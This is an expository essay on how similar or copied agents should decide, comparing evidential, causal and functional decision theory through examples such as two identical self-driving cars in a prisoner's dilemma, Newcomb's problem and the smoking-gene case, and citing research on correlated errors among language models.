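# Correlated Decisions Without Causal Links: How Similar Agents Should Choose, and What Learning Algorithms Do

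## What does it mean for two decisions to be correlated without a causal link?

Two decisions are correlated without a causal link when learning what one agent chose changes the probability of what the other chose, although neither choice affects the other. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Conitzer (2019) describes two self-driving cars of the same make that pass each other on the road, each acting for its owner. Each car can play Aggressive or Defensive. Aggressive is better for a car whatever the other one does, yet both owners do better when both cars play Defensive than when both play Aggressive. Because the cars run the same algorithm, they are sure to make the same choice, and Conitzer remarks that one may therefore feel that even a selfish car should play Defensive.

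Conitzer attached no numbers to the story. The payoffs below fit it, with this car's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other car Defensive | Other car Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| This car Defensive | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| This car Aggressive | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In game theorists' terms, Defensive is cooperating and Aggressive is defecting. A lone defector gets the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors, and a lone cooperator. A game with payoffs in this order is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested accomplices in separate cells who must each decide whether to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get credit for discovering it, having had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950.

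The table supports two short arguments with opposite conclusions. The first is that the car should play Aggressive because it is the dominant act, meaning it does better than its alternatives whatever the other agent does. If the other car plays Defensive, Aggressive scores 3 and Defensive scores 2. If the other car plays Aggressive, Aggressive scores 1 and Defensive scores 0, so the advantage is exactly 1 in both cases.

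But because the cars are identical and face the same scene, the two cells in which they act differently cannot occur. The remaining outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, so the car should play Defensive.

The arithmetic in both arguments is correct, but they differ on whether a car comparing its options should hold fixed the other car's act or the fact that the two acts match.

### Where the correlation comes from

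Events that do not affect each other often occur together. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events coincide more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, some earlier event caused both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%.

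Shared circumstances can correlate decisions in the same way. For example, two cars of unrelated makes both slow down when they drive into the same fog. A correlation of this kind disappears once the common cause is known, an effect Reichenbach called screening off. If we know the food was bad, the leading man's illness is no further evidence that the leading lady is ill. Likewise, if the fog is all the two cars have in common, a car that has already detected the fog learns nothing more about the other car from its own slowing down.

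Shared training or design is a less visible source of correlation. The best measurements come from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and many AI agents. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 LLMs, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on the right answers anyway. On one leaderboard, both models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair, from Google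 and a firm named Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built the models. The paper's possible explanations include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning on human feedback. The answers to some questions may also have leaked into the training data. These results on test answers and predictions make it likely that such models would also match in a game like that of the two cars, but they do not show how often.

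Two agents' decisions are most tightly linked when the agents run the same algorithm on the same input. A copy is an agent that runs the same decision algorithm as another, and a near-copy runs a similar one. If the algorithm is deterministic, two copies with the same input must give the same output, just as two pocket calculators must agree on 7 × 8. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that to meet these conditions, two agents built on language models would need the same base model, quantization (the rounding of the model's numbers to save memory), surrounding software and instructions. Random sampling also weakens the link, since two copies that draw their own random numbers can act differently. The inputs can differ slightly too, as when two cars meet on a slope and only one is driving uphill.

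Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that copying is normal for software, and that different people may well use copies or near-copies of the same program to act for them. When two copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other once, without communicating, they are in a twin prisoner's dilemma. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the case for two identical copies of an AI agent, and older philosophical writing describes it for human twins or replicas.

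Several familiar routes to cooperation resemble cooperation between correlated agents, but in each of them one agent's act affects the other's. The simplest is communication, as when one car flashes its headlights and the other gives way. Another is repetition. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Defecting against it today causes it to defect tomorrow, so a player who cares enough about the future has a selfish reason to cooperate. Reputation works through third parties, as when a player who hears that you cheated someone else refuses to cooperate with you. Even a program that reads its opponent's source code, and cooperates only if the two texts are identical, is responding to the other side's act of submitting that text.

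Suppose a technician overrides one car at the last moment and forces it to play Aggressive. If the cars signal to each other or will meet again, this changes the other car's behaviour, now or later. In the case at issue, a single encounter without signals, the other car behaves the same as it would have without the override. The cars' actions match only when each car's own algorithm chooses them.

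### Two ways to score an act

Decision theorists have turned the two arguments about the cars into two general rules. An agent following either rule picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The rules differ in which probabilities they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that gives the highest expected value once the agent conditions on having done it. Write a for an act, s for a possible state of the world (here, what the other car does), U(a, s) for the payoff when the two come together, and P(s | a) for the probability of s given a. The score of an act is

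V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s), summed over the states s.

Causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. When the act has no influence on the state, the score is

U(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over the same states.

The only change is that P(s) replaces P(s | a). For cases where the act may influence something, the philosopher David Lewis took s to be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The form of the formula stays the same.

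A coin of unknown bias, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the motive for the change. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, but the first toss doesn't influence the second. Causal decision theorists hold that agents should choose based on what their actions influence, and disregard what those actions are merely evidence for.

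The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the difference between EDT and CDT to two kinds of supposing. If you learned that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944, you would infer that something, perhaps sabotage, had stopped Hitler from using them, since you know that he did not. If you instead imagine how the war would have gone had the weapons programme succeeded, you will probably conclude that he would have used them. EDT treats the agent's act as a fact to learn and draw inferences from, while CDT treats it as a change to a world that is otherwise the same up to that moment.

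Now take near-copies instead of perfect ones, and let each car put the chance that the other matches its choice at 90%, whichever choice that is. Under EDT the scores are:

- Defensive: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- Aggressive: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Defensive wins. For CDT the car needs a single probability, q, that the other car is Defensive, and uses it for both acts:

- Defensive: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q
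- Aggressive: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 1 = 2q + 1

Aggressive scores 1 more than Defensive whatever q is. At q = 0.5, Defensive scores 1 and Aggressive scores 2. The 90% does affect q. A car that is certain it will play Defensive should set q to 0.9, and one that is certain it will play Aggressive should set it to 0.1. But changing q raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, so Aggressive still scores higher.

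Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which rule a rational agent should follow. Under functional decision theory, a more recent proposal, the agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output wherever that algorithm runs.

### Newcomb's problem

In the standard test case for the two theories, only one player chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes its conditions. A predictor examines you and forecasts your choice. You then face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The contents are fixed before you start deliberating, and you know how accurate the predictor is.

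Taking both boxes is dominant, since it yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. CDT therefore takes both, however good the predictor. For EDT the accuracy matters. Call it R, and let it be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Then

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R at 90% these come to $900,000 and $101,000. One box scores higher when 2R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. That is hardly better than a coin toss, but such a slight correlation is enough because the thousand is so small compared with the million. Cutting the million to $10,000 would raise the threshold to 55%.

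One of Neal's conditions, that the predictor's accuracy has to hold for you given everything else you know when you choose, applies to correlated decisions generally. Neal discusses a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, while her classmates jeer at anyone who takes a single box. Before she decides, she can work out that philosophy students take both boxes and that her opaque box is therefore empty. Even if the predictor is right 99% of the time, her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box. Likewise, the other car's act can lose its correlation with this car's if this car already has independent information that settles what the other will do.

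Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each prisoner also faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictor. It doesn't matter that the other prisoner forecasts nothing, or that the two may choose at the same moment. Lewis thought the essential point was that a prisoner's choice has no causal effect on whether he gets the million, while a process that could be used to predict that choice determines whether he gets it. The best such process would be to build a replica of the prisoner and see what it does, but even a poor replica would be enough because the required accuracy is so low.

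The two cars fit Lewis's pattern exactly. Playing Aggressive adds 1 to a car's own payoff whatever the other car does, like the thousand dollars. A car also gets 2 more if the other car plays Defensive, like the million.

### Policies and equilibria

So far each car has been choosing a single act. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every situation the agent may face. "Defensive towards cars of my own make, Aggressive towards all others" is a policy, and so is "Defensive with probability 0.7, whoever is coming". A car's software amounts to a policy, and the manufacturer chooses it. An encounter between two of its own cars poses no puzzle for the manufacturer under either theory, because its choice of software causes what both cars do, so it only has to compare a payoff of 2 for each car with a payoff of 1 for each.

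Game theory usually analyzes such encounters using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If both cars are Defensive, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching alone. If one is Defensive and the other Aggressive, the Defensive car can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. If both are Aggressive, a car that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so mutual aggression is the game's only equilibrium. But two copies of a deterministic algorithm with the same input always make the same choice, so the one-sided changes this definition considers never occur between them.

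## Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose?

Evidentialists say yes. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, advises people to think about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause. When a car plays Defensive against its copy, its choice reveals that the copy does too. Causalists accept this but deny that it gives the car any reason to play Defensive.

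### The dominance argument

Applied to the cars, the main argument for CDT has three premises.

1. This car's choice has no effect on what the other car does.
2. Whatever the other car does, this car gets 1 more by playing Aggressive.
3. If one act does better than another in every case, and the agent's choice has no effect on which case holds, the agent should prefer the better act.

So the car should play Aggressive, however similar the cars are, because none of the premises depends on their similarity. Lewis accepted this implication. He thought it rational to defect no matter how alike two partners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

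Evidentialists reject the third premise. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun by not studying, so dominance reasoning favors not studying. Yet she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't, so studying scores 0.1 on the textbook's scale and not studying scores −0.6. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning misleads her, because passing depends on studying. Causalists think only causal dependence invalidates the reasoning, while evidentialists think probabilistic dependence does too. On the evidentialist view, a car that expects a 90% match therefore makes the student's mistake if it reasons by dominance.

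The textbook supports the causalist side with the example of a friend who can see what the other car has chosen and will signal which act is better for you. She will signal Aggressive whatever the other car has chosen, so you already know her advice and may as well follow it. An evidentialist can answer that a friend who had foreseen your exam result would likewise signal "don't study", whether the result was a pass or a fail. Such advice is worth following only if your choice is independent of what the friend knows, and the two sides still disagree about which kind of independence that requires.

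Lewis's proof that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem implies that a person should reason the same way about both, but it favours neither theory. People who take one box do so because those who decline the thousand probably get the million. They should therefore also cooperate with a like-minded partner, because cooperators probably have cooperating partners. People who take both boxes should defect. The two theories conflict only when the agent's average confidence in a match exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the gain from defecting divided by the gain from the other's cooperation. In the example of the two cars, the threshold is 75%.

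### The argument from success

Two EDT cars that meet as copies get 2 each, and two CDT cars get 1 each. In Newcomb's problem the gap is about a million dollars against a thousand. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out an argument that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price built on such results:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box do better on average than people who take both.
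2. Everyone can see this.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already out of reach when they chose: "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook compares airline passengers: people in business class are richer on average than people in economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. The same reply applies to the cars. The EDT car met a Defensive car and got 2 when it could have had 3. The CDT car got only 1, but it had met an Aggressive car and its only alternative was 0. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops this reply into a causalist theory on which the mark of a rational agent is the wealth it creates in the long run, not the wealth it ends up with.

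Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anyone. He looked for an argument, acceptable to both sides, that a good predictor can enrich irrational people whatever rationality turns out to be, but he did not find one. Suppose a predictor leaves a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then one-boxers find the million, so taking one box is excellent evidence of a million and EDT recommends it, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the irrational choice is taking both boxes leads to a similar contradiction. An evidentialist can therefore never expect, when choosing, that the irrational option will pay better. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff, and Adam Bales defends a similar verdict in *Richness and rationality* (2018).

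Lewis's proof covers a single choice with an announced reward. Weatherson found a game with several stages in which the followers of EDT end up poorer. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces Up or Down. A demon, who has predicted the player's strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
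|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, an EDT player compares two cases in which the demon has predicted correctly. If the player always announces Up, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so the player gets 34 on average. If the player announces Down after tails, the demon works out the coin and the player gets 44. The EDT player therefore announces Down. But this strategy also reveals the coin when it lands heads, so the player then gets 40 instead of an even chance at 400. The EDT player averages 42 overall, while a player following a causal theory that Gallow defends always announces Up and averages 127.

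Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 were changed to anything below 60, EDT would do better, although each theory would still make the same choices as before. Success in one chosen game is therefore a poor way to compare theories that judge each act by what can still happen, and Weatherson thinks evidentialists can't consistently rely on it. Theories that judge a whole strategy from the outset can still use the success argument.

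Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the disagreement over Newcomb's problem as one about experimental design. A pharmacist testing a drug varies the drug and controls for everything else. If a decision theorist varies the act and controls for the prediction, people who take both boxes end up a thousand dollars richer. If the theorist instead varies the decision theory that people follow, the prediction varies with it, and followers of a one-boxing theory tend to get the million. EDT fails this second test when people can see into both boxes, because its followers take both, an accurate predictor foresees this, and they end up poor.

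### The smoking gene

Lewis also objected that EDT ranks acts by how welcome the news of them would be, even when the news concerns something the agent can't change. In his words, EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" (quoted in Isaacs and Levinstein 2024, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*). Gallow, in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, distinguishes news that the world is good from news that the act can make it better. He holds that the first is no reason to act.

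The usual illustration is a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose this were true, and half of a population of 1,600 people carried the gene.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 700 | 630 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
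| Non-carriers | 100 | 10 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

Overall, smokers get cancer four times as often as non-smokers, but smoking makes no difference among carriers or among non-carriers. The whole gap arises because most smokers are carriers.

The textbook uses the same 80% and 20%, and gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. If someone applies EDT to the bottom row, the scores are:

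- smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- not smoking: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2

A person who chooses not to smoke gives up a pleasure and is no safer for it. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 1 whether or not the person has the gene, and almost everyone thinks CDT is right about this case.

Evidentialists reply that EDT, correctly applied, recommends smoking too. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which they can feel before they act. Suppose a craving shows for certain that a woman is a carrier. Her risk of cancer is then 90% whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores −8 and not smoking scores −9. If the absence of a craving shows that she isn't a carrier, smoking scores 0 and not smoking scores −1. EDT recommends smoking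 in both cases, because she already knows whether she has the gene and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

The defence assumes that the gene works through a desire and that people know their own desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on an earlier book by Ahmed, questions both assumptions. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Ahmed answers that such a person really chooses between not smoking and trying to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The commentary accepts this answer but sees no reason why a rational person must know all her desires.

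It modifies the case so that the gene produces a craving so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so all of them smoke. You lack the gene but don't know it, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. If you abstain, you can be confident that you don't carry the gene. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, even though it does nothing for your health. The defence thus protects EDT only when the agent has access to whatever produces the correlation. The philosopher Simon Huttegger has used models of deliberation to argue that the defence covers more cases than critics supposed, including Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't think it always works.

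### Does the same defence separate twins?

If a car could break its correlation with a copy by examining itself, EDT would recommend Aggressive, as CDT does. Whether self-examination can break the correlation depends on why the two cars match.

Suppose a fleet uses two software releases in equal numbers, and each car meets only cars with the same release. The cautious release plays Defensive 90% of the time, and the bold release plays it 10% of the time. Each car randomizes independently, so two cars that meet make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For a car that knows only this match rate, EDT gives 1.64 for Defensive and 1.36 for Aggressive.

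Now suppose the car can read its own release number. If it has the cautious release, the other car is Defensive with probability 90% whatever this car does, so Defensive scores 1.8 and Aggressive scores 2.8. If it has the bold release, Defensive scores 0.2 and Aggressive scores 1.2. EDT now recommends Aggressive in both cases, because the release number plays the same role as the craving.

The defence fails if both cars run the same deterministic program, which chooses by calculating. Before the calculation ends, a car may know its code, its payoffs and all its sensor readings, but its copy shares all of these. The two cars must therefore choose the same action, though neither yet knows which. A car can't detect anything beforehand that would make its choice uninformative about its copy's.

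The car could escape only by first predicting its own result, but then it would have nothing left to decide. Lewis made this point about a person already certain he will take both boxes. Such a person has stopped deliberating, and EDT can't score taking only one box for him because he gives it a probability of zero.

With near-copies, the car has to work out how much of the match between their choices comes from facts it has already observed, such as the release number or the fog, and how much comes from reasoning it hasn't finished. Under EDT, only the second part supports cooperation. Ahmed's position fits this distinction. According to the commentary on his book, he rejects most supposedly realistic Newcomb problems, including the medical ones, and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

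### Estimating a correlation from other agents' choices

EDT requires the probability of the other agent's act given this agent's act and everything else this agent knows. Records of past choices show only how often certain acts went together among the recorded agents, and agents who chose differently usually differed in other ways too. For example, doctors may give a drug to the sickest patients, so patients who receive it die more often than patients who don't. A patient would be foolish to refuse the drug because of that comparison.

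Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the uncritical use of such frequencies naive EDT. Sophisticated EDT first conditions on the confounders, variables that produce a misleading correlation between the act and the outcome. The agent has to find the right reference class, the group of agents whose record applies to it. A car in the two-release fleet should look only at encounters between cars that run its own release and have similar sensor readings. The 82% match for the whole fleet combines two groups, and within each group one car's act carries no information about the other's.

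A reference class can also lack the cases that matter. Suppose everyone who applies naive EDT to the smoking table decides to abstain. The smokers in the table must then have reasoned differently or known something more, so their cancer rate is a poor guide to what a naive EDT reasoner could infer from choosing to smoke. Similarly, records of cars that chose at random are a poor guide to whether two cars that choose by calculation will match.

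Medical researchers deal with such problems by assigning treatments at random, but randomizing decisions would remove the correlation the agent wants to measure. Like the technician's override, forcing randomly selected cars to play Aggressive would break the match even between exact copies. An evidentialist car needs records of pairs that decided for themselves, using the same kind of reasoning and the same information as the pair in question.

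If exact copies always choose Defensive in a certain situation, there will be no record of what happens when they choose Aggressive there. The car must then rely on similar situations or slightly different versions of the software, or on its knowledge that both cars run the same code.

Vassend objects that the difference between EDT and CDT vanishes if theorists on both sides may justify their probabilities however they like. But a difference remains for copies, because the match between their choices remains after the car has conditioned on everything it knows, and CDT gives that match no weight.

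### Paying for a weaker warning

Because EDT responds to news, an EDT agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. In one of the textbook's exercises, the demon in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the closed box unless you pay £100,000. An EDT agent who sees the contents will take both boxes, whether or not the closed box is empty. If the demon's predictions are 95% accurate here too, the agent expects to get about £51,000 if the contents are revealed. If they stay hidden, it will take only the closed box and expects £950,000 before subtracting the payment, so it pays.

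Isaacs and Levinstein think there are worse cases for EDT than this kind, in which the agent at least gets protection against a later choice that it now regards as bad. They constructed one in which the agent pays and gets nothing. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before any torture, they put him through two rounds with a signal light and erase his memory after the first. The light matches the coin 90% of the time, with red for tails and green for heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

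Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one light bright and the other dim, to avoid a dispute about how to update on an experience one may have twice. If John doesn't pay, a given light is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, so seeing red makes him 90% sure of torture. If he is someone who pays, a light is red more often: 94.5% of the time after tails and 14.5% after heads, averaged over the two rounds. Seeing red then makes him 86.7% sure of torture, since 94.5/(94.5 + 14.5) = 0.867.

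Under EDT, that drop of about three percentage points is easily worth a dollar or two. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Those who pay see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. This time the argument from success counts against EDT, because people who pay lose money and are tortured just as often.

In a version of the case without memory loss, John has a twin, and both are sure they will choose alike. The tickle defence does not help in either version, because the correlation is with the choice itself.

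Isaacs and Levinstein discuss two defences of EDT. In the first, Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend altering one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT doesn't recommend. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but hold that EDT's verdict on John is wrong whatever one calls it. In the second, an evidentialist could require that an act still look best once the agent is sure of taking it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this would plausibly change the verdict, but are sceptical of the requirement because it rules out every option in some problems.

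Their argument is strong against EDT's formula but weaker against cooperation between copies. John's chance of torture is 50% whatever people like him choose, whereas cars that play Defensive against their copies get 2 instead of 1.

### Bets on the past

CDT has awkward cases too. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses two that Ahmed devised. In one, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on the proposition P, that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws guarantee that you keep it down.

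| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT gives P the same probability p whether or not you raise your arm. Raising it has an expected payoff of 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down has an expected payoff of 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose a dollar, whereas if you keep it down, P is true and you win a dollar. The payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the two-car case, with the past in place of the other car.

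Ahmed's other case concerns a deterministic law L that you are confident is true. You can assert L or deny it, and you care only about speaking the truth. CDT, as usually formulated, holds the past fixed when it considers acts you won't perform. If L is true and you are going to assert it, then denying it from the same past would have broken L, so the denial would have been true. CDT therefore never ranks asserting L above denying it, however confident you are in L.

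A causalist can instead hold the laws fixed and suppose that the past would have been slightly different if you had acted differently. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Kment shows that this version fails when the bet is reworded. The new proposition refers to yesterday's actual state by name, so its truth doesn't change when we imagine a different past, and CDT again chooses the losing act.

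Kment traces these errors to violating a principle he calls Fixity. If you are certain that something is true and that your decision doesn't affect it, you should hold it fixed when you evaluate each option. In the arm bet, you are certain that the past and the laws fit whatever you do. But CDT still counts the chance of winning $10, which you could win only by raising your arm when the past and the laws guarantee that you don't.

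Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. Agents who are certain that those facts determine their act should follow EDT, and agents who are certain that they don't should follow CDT. An agent who is unsure should take a weighted average of each act's EDT and CDT scores. As a result, Kment accepts the third premise of the dominance argument only in a restricted form.

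On this view, a car that is certain that it and its copy are deterministic should play Defensive. The shared program and matching inputs were in place before either car decided, and they rule out the outcomes in which the cars act differently. If each car's last step were truly random instead, Kment's rule would reduce to CDT and recommend Aggressive.

The essay *Can you control the past?* goes further, arguing that you can control what a deterministic software twin with identical inputs does, without any causal contact. On this view, you move your twin's arm in another room by moving your own. Kment's theory doesn't depend on this claim, because it only rules out combinations of acts that the agent already knows to be impossible.

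## Does running the same algorithm change the answer?

Some writers hold that two copies of an agent are linked by logic, like two calculators given the same sum, and not just by a statistical pattern. On this view, an agent that chooses an act determines what its program returns, so it should consider, for each possible output, what would happen if every copy returned it.

### Superrationality

In a June 1983 magazine column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Douglas Hofstadter described a game he had set for twenty friends. Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated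 and $19 if everyone defected.

Hofstadter hoped that everyone would cooperate. He argued that if reason alone dictates an answer to the game, all the players will reach it in the same way, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Similarly, two pupils in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. Each player should therefore cooperate, because universal cooperation pays each of them $57 and universal defection pays $19. He thought this held even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will now expect the other pupils' envelopes to contain 39, but her correction doesn't change their contents. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

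Superrational players use the same method, but it need not lead them to the same act. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, but only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. Nobody wins if they all do the same thing. The best shared method is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on a particular number, which gives about a 38% chance of exactly one telegram.

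Fourteen of the friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone else thought as he did. He had felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he expected six or seven cooperators and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had modeled the others on his own mind but left out the calculation that led him to defect.

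Hofstadter assumed, without deriving it, that the players would reach the same answer. A valid argument should convince every rational thinker, but there may be no valid argument that settles this game. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, thought the problem had no rational solution, and defected. A causalist can also agree that all rational players will give the same answer, but hold that the answer is to defect.

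If the two cars run copies of the same program, we no longer have to assume that their choices match. But the causalist's objection remains, because the cars could match by both playing Aggressive.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a rule for choosing between such matching outcomes in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results.

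The theory relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it, even if they differ in design and have no common history. Two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even on opposite sides of the universe. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a clerk who copies down a calculator's result would have written something else if the result had been different. A coincidental similarity doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

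An FDT agent goes through four steps.

1. It draws a graph of what depends on what, with a node for the output of its own decision function given what it now observes.
2. It draws arrows from that node to everything that depends on the output, such as its own act, a copy's act or an accurate prediction.
3. For each possible act, it sets the node to that act and recalculates whatever lies downstream, leaving the rest alone.
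4. It performs the act with the highest expected payoff.

CDT differs in where the agent intervenes. Write x for what the agent observes, F(x) for the output of its decision function, and U for the payoff. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(…) means setting a variable from outside and updating only its effects. Then

- CDT picks the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), x]
- FDT picks the act a with the highest E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

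The graph has to contain a node for the calculation that uses the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless because the agent can name the result before knowing what it is.

For the two cars, let F be what their shared software returns when a car of the same make approaches. Arrows run from F to both cars' acts, so setting F to Defensive makes both cars Defensive, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to Aggressive makes both Aggressive, for a payoff of 1. FDT therefore recommends Defensive. CDT recommends Aggressive because it sets only the deciding car's act.

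The method also works when the match is imperfect. Suppose a fault makes each car do the opposite of what its software returns 5% of the time, independently of the other. In the payoff table, a car gets 2 if the other is Defensive, plus 1 if it is itself Aggressive. Setting F to Defensive therefore scores 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, and setting it to Aggressive scores 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05.

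EDT and FDT give the same answer about the cars, but not about every correlation. In the smoking case, the gene doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so no arrow runs from the function to the gene and an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that case is too confused to settle much, and prefer one about termites. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

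She receives the letter. Under EDT, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so paying scores −$1,000 and refusing scores −$1,000,000, and she pays. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because the correlation holds however well she knows her own mind. For FDT, let p be the chance of termites. If her function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 otherwise. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Her answer affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so she refuses.

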